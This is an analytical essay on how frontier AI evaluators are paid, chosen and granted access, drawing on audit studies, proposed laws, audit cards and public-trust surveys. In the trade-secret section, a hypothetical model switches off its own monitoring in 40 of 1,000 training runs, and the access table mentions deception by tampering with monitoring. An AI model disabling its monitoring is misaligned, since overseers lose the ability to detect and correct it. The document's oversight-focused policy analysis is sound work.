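Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a single package, so the experiment did not separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements, and re-checks are a weak deterrent if an auditor can still win business by being lenient. An AI scheme that copied only the central pool might therefore fail.

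Gujarat adopted the reform in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the study, thinks it helped that even the industries and auditors agreed the old system wasn't working. Industry had earlier asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never acted on them, but the court refused.

An AI version would be harder to run. Two engineers can compare their measurements of the same chimney's emissions, but there is no agreed way to measure how deceptive a model is, so a pool would struggle to decide which evaluators to reward for accuracy. It could still pay a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the first one's tests. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people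 work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI models.

### Auditors in supply chains

Payment also seems to matter in a very different kind of audit, that of working conditions in factories. Many large brands pay private auditors to check their suppliers' factories, but sometimes the supplier pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits in 66 countries. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the brand did, an average of 5.9 rather than 6.5. They also reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, while better-trained auditors reported more violations.

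The researchers compared each factory with itself over time, so differences between good and bad factories cannot explain these results. But they did not assign payment at random, and nobody went back to count the violations the auditors had missed. The effects are also small. The results support rotating individual auditors if the replacements are equally well trained, but they don't suggest that every company-paid auditor is worthless.

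Independent evaluators can also do poor work. *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* (Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, 2020), a study of one global clothing brand, found that the brand's own employees audited its suppliers better than independent auditors did. An outsider with no loyalty to the factory may still be careless, while a brand has its own reputation to protect. The equivalent in AI would be a bank or hospital that sends its own experts to examine a model before buying it. Such customers might test thoroughly for dangers to themselves, but they have less reason to look for dangers to everyone else.

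### Auditors whom the developer hires

In the simplest arrangement for AI, the developer picks an evaluator, agrees the terms and usually pays, though some evaluators refuse payment. Gujarat abandoned this kind of arrangement, but the six companies that signed the White House Accord will appoint their auditors this way, as large online platforms already do under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Supporters of letting developers hire their own evaluators can point out that this needs no new law and that work can start at once. The developer can also match the evaluator to the problem, for example by choosing biologists to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. A company that wants to know the truth about its model has good reason to hire a demanding evaluator.

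A developer that chooses its own evaluator can hire a lenient one if it has something to hide. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer to invite it back, and the developer can attach conditions. In November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran independently on OpenAI's released models, but needed the company's approval to publish work based on access before release. Some evaluators have since won better terms, but a developer can still decline to renew those terms.

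### Licensed verifiers

The law professor Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to achieve them. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these organisations, and the government can hold the organisation to account if it fails. She argues that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, and that any detailed rule they write will soon be out of date. Private regulators are closer to the technology, and competition should push them to find better ways of checking it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who compares the idea to bank supervision, supports a version that the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation.

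Several legislatures have considered this approach. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability. California's SB 813 would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed in 2026. Virginia is studying the idea.

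The main criticism of these proposals is AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law and AI has republished. The developer would typically still choose and pay its verifier, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lax one. Wider research on auditing gives this worry some support. A review by Short and Toffel, summarised in Harvard Business School's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, found that monitors tend to be more lenient when they face more competition. Hadfield relies on competition to improve standards, but it may lower them if the customers are the companies under inspection.

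A licence is some protection, because a verifier who loses it loses every customer. But the government has to be able to recognise bad work, and Gujarat's auditors also risked losing their certification. With so few large developers, a verifier might have only three clients and would lose a third of its income if one left. The FRONTIER Act would be stronger if the government assigned verifiers to developers and paid someone to repeat part of their work. Both changes would keep the private-sector expertise that Hadfield wants to use.

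### Mandatory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay for the resulting harm, so it wants an accurate evaluation before setting a premium. The insurer would hire outside evaluators or employ its own. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer, but that insurer would be risking its own capital.

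The insurers who fund crash tests can learn from millions of claims, but insurers have hardly any record of serious accidents caused by AI. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that insurers had asked governments to settle whether they could exclude AI risks from their policies, which suggests that some would prefer not to cover them.

Insurance also gives weak incentives to prevent the largest disasters, because every policy caps its payout. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage in a year and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million and would set its evaluation budget based on that smaller figure. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms such as fraud or faulty code better than the catastrophes that most worry AI safety researchers.

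### A levy and an assigned evaluator

A pool funded by a levy on every large developer would come closest to the Gujarat design. An independent body would assign the evaluators and set their fees, so the developer could not dismiss an evaluator or reward a favourable report.

The levy should be able to raise enough money. Brundage and colleagues guess that the most thorough audits could cost several million dollars a year per company. If six developers each needed $5 million of auditing a year, the levy would have to raise $30 million a year, less than a twentieth of what the FDA collects from tobacco companies. But Brundage and colleagues list the levy only as one of several options that deserve research, and no major developer or legislature seems to have adopted it.

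The shortage of evaluators is a bigger problem. If only three organisations can test for deception and two have recent ties to the developer, a random draw has only one candidate. Evaluators would also move between competing companies, which would increase the risk of leaks. A developer might fairly object that its assigned team lacked the right skills, so the body running the pool would need a way to hear such complaints without letting companies reject every demanding evaluator. Somebody would also have to appoint that body, which would be an obvious target for lobbying.

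### Supervisors who work inside

Bank supervisors in the United States work inside the largest banks throughout the year. They can demand any record and order a bank to change how it operates. Embedded AI evaluators have neither power, so supervising AI developers in the same way would require a law that granted both.

A supervisor who is always present could see a dangerous decision coming, rather than reading about it later as an annual auditor would. But supervisors are open to the same cultural capture as embedded evaluators, and they can notice a problem and do too little about it. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its supervisors' work and concluded that they had found weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Bank examination reports are confidential, so the public usually cannot tell whether supervisors are doing their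 job.

A developer does not choose or pay a statutory government evaluator, such as the EU AI Office, or decide what it may see. Such an evaluator need not have staff permanently on site. It is politically vulnerable because a government can cut its budget, replace its leaders or tell it to treat a national champion leniently. It also has to compete with AI companies for staff.

Governments could reduce the staffing problem by checking the evaluators instead of every model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, want national bodies to certify outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. They model it on the board that inspects American accounting firms. Adding such a body to almost any of the other designs could provide the re-checks they lack.

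### How much the evaluator has to see

An honest evaluator with little access can still produce a misleading report. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that the auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For instance, a developer's public model may be well protected while its staff use a more powerful version internally with few safeguards.

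They propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level requires more access than the one before.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its programming interface, with some safeguards off, plus a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
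| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of computing power, safety documents and staff across several departments | Secret projects and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
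| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of data centres, with several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the highest anyone had achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for all advanced models and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 with enough investment. METR's autumn study of Anthropic came close to level 2 in its length, interviews and internal data, but it examined only one question.

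The levels also affect who can pay the auditor. At level 1, an auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds waiting periods between jobs and requires the auditor to have several sources of income. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay. By this standard, an auditor paid by the developer can never offer high assurance, however much information it can see. That rule seems sensible, since a company willing to deceive its auditor would also be willing to use the fee as leverage. Some contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work if developers adopted its proposals, but the rule against payment by developers would bring them little money.

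Developers can give evaluators deep access without letting them download the model, by having them test its internals remotely. In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible, and by late 2026 several evaluators were working on site. The nonprofit OpenMined has also worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to try out software that hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. So far the software has worked only on small systems that no customer uses.

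### When developers want outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, takes a narrower view. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate". It says an assessor can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the same safety claims by different methods, or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks. The forum holds that outside work can complement internal safety processes but does not replace them.

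The forum thinks assessment is most valuable when a model is near a dangerous level of capability, when the company is relying on a new kind of safeguard, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For a model far from that level, a targeted check may be enough. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly describes outside evaluations as "additional evidence" for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards.

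Some of this is sound, because repeating every test would be expensive, good evaluators are scarce, and a small update to a harmless model does not need a year of scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues also want to match the depth of an audit to the risk. But the forum leaves the developer to judge how close its model is to being dangerous, which is one of the judgments an outsider most needs to check. A company that wrongly thinks its model is safe would order the lightest assessment. Supplying extra staff helps the developer but is not a check on it, so it should not count as independent review.

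Companies' own rules don't yet fully address this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that some lacked genuinely independent audits or did not make clear who had authority to decide.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Gujarat's plants cleaned up because the board could punish them. AI developers rarely face a comparable threat, and there is little public sign that evaluations change what they do. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Casper and three co-researchers published through Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 211 findings of possible safety hazards in particular models or developers, 179 of which met its criteria for significant risk.

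For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

A developer might fix a fault quietly because announcing it would help attackers, or might have found the same fault itself and see no reason to credit an outsider, so the 86% is not the share of warnings that companies ignored. But the public then cannot tell a company that fixes everything in private from one that fixes nothing. The developer should have to answer each serious finding within a fixed time, as with platform audits in the EU, and the evaluator should also check the repair.

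### Who should have to prove what

Some critics reject the premise of AI safety evaluation. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators let companies proceed until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. The essay argues that companies should instead have to prove that their research is safe before they continue, because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. It adds that evaluators cannot supply this proof, since the AI Security Institute itself says it does not aim to designate any system as safe. It also argues that evaluators' work draws money and attention away from campaigns for binding laws.

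The Belfer figures support part of this argument, because a finding that leads to no binding action protects few people. But readers who replied to the essay pointed out that AI laws already exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They also said that a government can act faster if competent evaluators are already working. One compared AI to medicines. American drug law tightened in stages, and in 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, Congress required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked.

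The essay is right that developers should carry the burden of proving that the most dangerous models are safe, because they know more and profit from the risk. But shifting the burden would increase the need for evaluators, since a company's proof is worth little unless someone else examines it. If a law required written safety arguments before release, a review like those METR has done of Anthropic's arguments could stop a model from being released. The essay's objection is therefore strongest against evaluators who only test finished models and publish the scores.

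### When the evidence is a trade secret

Suppose an evaluator at Norland, the fictional developer, studies a model's training logs and finds that the model switched off its own monitoring in 40 of 1,000 runs, and that Norland's training method had rewarded it for doing so. Norland replies that the logs reveal a valuable method and are a trade secret. Norland is right, because a competitor could copy the method from the logs.

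*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this kind of conflict with sets. Let *P* be the information the developer wants to keep private and *R* the information the evaluator requires. A privacy problem exists whenever the two overlap (*P* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅). Norland's logs belong to both sets. The problem becomes mutual if Norland also demands the evaluator's hidden test questions to check the finding, because the evaluator fears that Norland will train the model to pass the test.

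**If Norland hired the evaluator**, the evaluator's powers depend on the contract. Under terms like those METR has at Anthropic, the evaluator could publish its conclusion and say that it rests on evidence Norland removed. Norland could publicly disagree, and readers couldn't tell who was right. Nobody could make Norland change its training method, and Norland could hire a different evaluator next time. Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation for disputes about access, which might settle who sees the test questions but would not fix the model.

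**If Norland needs insurance**, secrecy protects it much less. The insurer can read the logs under a confidentiality agreement and refuse to cover the model until Norland changes the training method. If the law forbids release without insurance, that refusal keeps the model off the market. Norland could try another insurer, but hiding the logs from it might invalidate the policy. The insurer might also accept the risk for a higher premium, particularly if a disaster would cost far more than the policy limit. Either way, the insurer has no reason to tell the public, and a refusal may not stop Norland from using the model internally.

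**If a government supervisor works inside Norland**, it can read the logs even if they are secret, and can order the company to stop using the training method. Norland could challenge the order in court as final agency action. A judge could examine the logs in private, which would protect the trade secret, and could review the test questions without giving Norland a copy to train on. But if the supervisor read the logs and wrongly decided that 40 runs in 1,000 were nothing to worry about, there would be no order to challenge, and people outside might never learn of the finding.

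## What makes the public trust an evaluator

Public trust in an evaluator is poor evidence that the evaluator deserves it. An evaluator that wrongly cleared a dangerous model could keep the public's confidence for years, because nobody outside would know about the mistake. Buyers of Volkswagen's diesels trusted laboratory tests that the company had cheated. Tobacco companies spent years trying to discredit an EPA finding that later evidence mostly supported. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. A developer can ignore a sound evaluator with few consequences if people distrust it, and a weak evaluator's approval gives false confidence to people who trust it.

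### Whom Americans want to test AI

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security, asked American adults who should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves (people could evidently choose more than one). Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which covers the two organisations' June 2026 survey of 3,152 adults, reports that people were using AI more but still had little trust in it.

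Three other surveys asked related questions. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, which the polling firm YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covered 1,690 adults. *AI Toplines* (2026), by the advocacy group AIPI, covered 1,007 likely voters in the same month.

| Survey | What people had to choose | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
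|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should run safety tests before release | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Anthropic | Whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 43% | 20% (federal) | 15% |
| Verasight | Whom they trust more to determine whether a particular model is safe | Not offered | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |
| AIPI | Who should set safety standards and check that companies meet them | Not offered | 62% | 24% |

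Independent experts ranked first in both surveys that offered them as an option. In the other two, respondents favoured the government over the companies by at least two to one, but they could not choose an independent body. An official could cite those two surveys to support government testing, and a private evaluator could cite Gallup's, but the results partly reflect which options the pollster offered.

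Anthropic had an interest in its survey's results, since it sells AI and has proposed mandatory independent testing. But it is unlikely to have invented the finding that people trust AI companies less than any other institution on the list. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found a similar order when it asked who should determine how advanced AI is developed. International scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three choices, and technology companies came fourth.

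Support for outside testing is broad, but many people have probably not thought much about it. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported requiring companies to have independent evaluators review their most powerful systems before deployment. That question had no "not sure" option. Verasight also asked about a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. When given the option, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion.

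A survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 found similar uncertainty. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) report in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI at six or more out of ten. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". The researchers interpret this as having no opinion, though it could equally mean distrust of everyone on the list. The next most popular choices were partnerships between countries and partnerships between government and business. The survey is weak evidence about evaluators, because running an AI system is a very different job from testing one.

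Most of the recent evidence is American, but in 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a British government body, commissioned a poll in nine countries. Between 59% (Japan) and 76% (Britain and Singapore) agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. Support for a government-backed institute was lower, from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy. Trust in governments to regulate AI also varies a lot between regions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that people in Southeast Asia trusted their own governments most, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical.

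### Confidence in government depends on who governs

In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Someone could hold both views if they doubt the government but still prefer it to a company that checks itself.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults that February for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

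The overall change was small because the two parties moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. The most likely reason is that a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one. Few people could have based their answers on the quality of the government's tests, because the government had published so little about them.

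A government evaluator in the United States may therefore lose the confidence of one party's voters at every change of president, even if its work stays the same. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, fixed terms for its leaders may not prevent this. A private evaluator is less exposed to this problem, although the complaints about METR's ties to effective altruism suggest that it too can acquire a political reputation.

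### When the assessed firm fails

A developer's failure could also damage trust in its evaluator. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX would be a good test case, but no pollster seems to have asked the public the same question about trust in the FAA before and after the crashes. Polls on whether people feel safe flying are a poor substitute because the answers also depend on airlines, pilots and recent news.

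There is better evidence about how other regulators reacted. Aviation authorities usually rely heavily on the certification done in the country where an aircraft is made. But after the second MAX crash, several grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The European regulator then did its own review and test flights, and let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, about two months after the FAA had. These regulators had the expertise to judge the FAA's work, and given what they had learned, it was reasonable for them to check it themselves. It is unknown whether passengers reacted the same way.

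An AI evaluator could suffer in the same way even if it had done nothing wrong. Suppose Norland lets an evaluator test one model for hacking skills, and another Norland model later helps someone make a poison. News reports might say that Norland's models had "passed independent testing". The evaluator could protect itself by stating prominently, before anything goes wrong, which models and dangers it did not examine.

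### Disclosure can lower trust in good work

Honest disclosure should ideally help people trust the right evaluators, but experiments in medicine suggest that it can also make them doubt good work. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers varied the quality of the trial's methods (high, medium or low) and the funding statement, which named either a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (a government funder), or was missing.

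The doctors could recognise good methods and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But they were only about half as willing to prescribe it when a drug company had paid for the trial as when the government had. They marked down company-funded trials at every level of quality.

Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, objected in an editorial that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data. He had a point, because patients lose out if doctors ignore a sound trial of a useful drug. But the doctors' suspicion had some basis. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than others, and that standard checks on the quality of their methods did not explain the difference. A sponsor can influence a result in ways that readers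 of the methods section won't see, such as choosing a weak drug for comparison. The doctors had reason to discount such trials somewhat, though nobody can say whether they did so by the right amount.

Disclosure may also change how the person disclosing behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to reveal this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. In a later experiment by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers could refuse a conflict of interest, and more of them did so when they had to disclose it. Disclosure therefore seems to work best when an evaluator can still turn down the money.

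An honest evaluator can therefore lose trust by disclosing its conflicts of interest. Suppose two evaluators test Norland's model equally well, and each accepts $1 million from Norland and lets it remove two paragraphs from the report. Only the first evaluator discloses these terms. Readers who react as the doctors did will trust the second one more, so evaluators have a reason to keep quiet. If every evaluator had to answer the same questions, they would no longer gain by staying silent. Readers could also compare real evaluators with each other, rather than comparing one that admits its conflicts with an imaginary one that has none.

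### Audit Cards

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of questions. An audit card is a structured summary of how an evaluation was done, which can be a separate document or part of the main report. It covers six things:

- **Who did it:** the evaluators' expertise and background.
- **What they tested:** the system, the purpose of the test, and what would make the result out of date.
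- **How they tested it:** the procedure, and how to interpret the scores.
- **Access and resources:** which version of the model they had, with or without safeguards, and how much time, money and computing power.
- **Integrity:** how the evaluators were chosen, who paid them, and any conflicts of interest.
- **Review:** who checked the work, and how readers can report errors.

The card should also justify the main choices and state the assumptions and limitations behind them.

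Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what was tested and 1.15 on how, but 0.35 on access and 0.15 on integrity. Only three gave details of how evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three tended to describe the people hired to provide a human comparison rather than the evaluators. No report stated when its findings would go out of date.

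A high audit card score doesn't show that an evaluator is independent, because the researchers scored only what a report disclosed. A report could earn full marks by explaining that nobody had reviewed it. Google's own paper on Gemini 1.5 had the highest average, 1.44, while METR's three reports scored between 0.78 and 0.89. Readers also have no easy way to check whether a card is true, and filling one in takes time that a small evaluator may not have. Audit cards are still useful, because a false answer to a specific question is easier to expose than an omission.

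Evaluators' disclosures have improved since then, and METR and Apollo now have the right to tell readers about redactions. But the rules have often left disclosure voluntary. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for disclosure about integrity and two for disclosure about access and resources.

### What developers disclosed in 2025

The Future of Life Institute compares what developers disclose about outside testing. Its late 2025 indicator on testing before release covered eight companies. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had mentioned no outside tests of the models assessed. Arrangements at the other five varied widely.

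| Developer | Who tested | Greatest access | Control over the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo | Early versions of the model | Testers could publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Nine named groups, including METR and Apollo | A version without safety training or filters; up to three weeks of continuous testing | OpenAI had the final say on what its own safety document included |
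| Google DeepMind | Unnamed organisations, which Google paid | Safety filters off; up to five weeks | Google's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports |
| xAI | Unnamed | A version without safety training or filters; more than five weeks | Testers could publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | A research academy under China's industry ministry | A version without safety training or filters; no limit on queries | Testers could publish without approval after release |

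No company did best on everything. xAI allowed the longest testing but did not name its testers, so nobody could judge their skill or ask them what they had found. Z.ai's publication terms were the most generous, but its tester answers to a government that wants Chinese AI companies to succeed. One of OpenAI's nine testing groups was a team from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, so few people would call that team independent.

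Much of this information came from the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Readers could check those answers if the evaluator published its own account of the same terms. A short account would be enough if it covered who chose and paid the evaluator, what access it asked for and didn't get, who could change the text, and whether anything removed affected the conclusions.

### What nobody has measured

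No question in these surveys named METR, Apollo or the AI Security Institute. People who told Gallup they wanted "independent experts" may have imagined university scientists with no ties to the industry. They might not count METR as independent if they knew it shares a building with some AI company staff, or they might be reassured to learn that it refuses the companies' money.

There also seems to be no experiment on how people react to disclosures by AI evaluators. Researchers could easily adapt the study of doctors by showing people the same safety report with different statements about payment, access and redactions. They would need to test both experts and the public, because the doctors could recognise a good trial, but most people can't tell a good AI evaluation from a bad one. Experts have trouble too. At a 2024 Stanford workshop, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said there was no clear framework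 for deciding which outside evaluators to trust and in what areas, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). The specialists Staufer and colleagues interviewed said people mostly judged evaluators informally, by reputation and past work.

No one appears to have tracked trust in a particular AI evaluator over time. The AI Security Institute's report on its own failed tests in July 2026 would have been a good opportunity. Admitting the mistakes may have lowered trust in the institute, or raised it by showing honesty, but without a survey from before the incident it is too late to find out.
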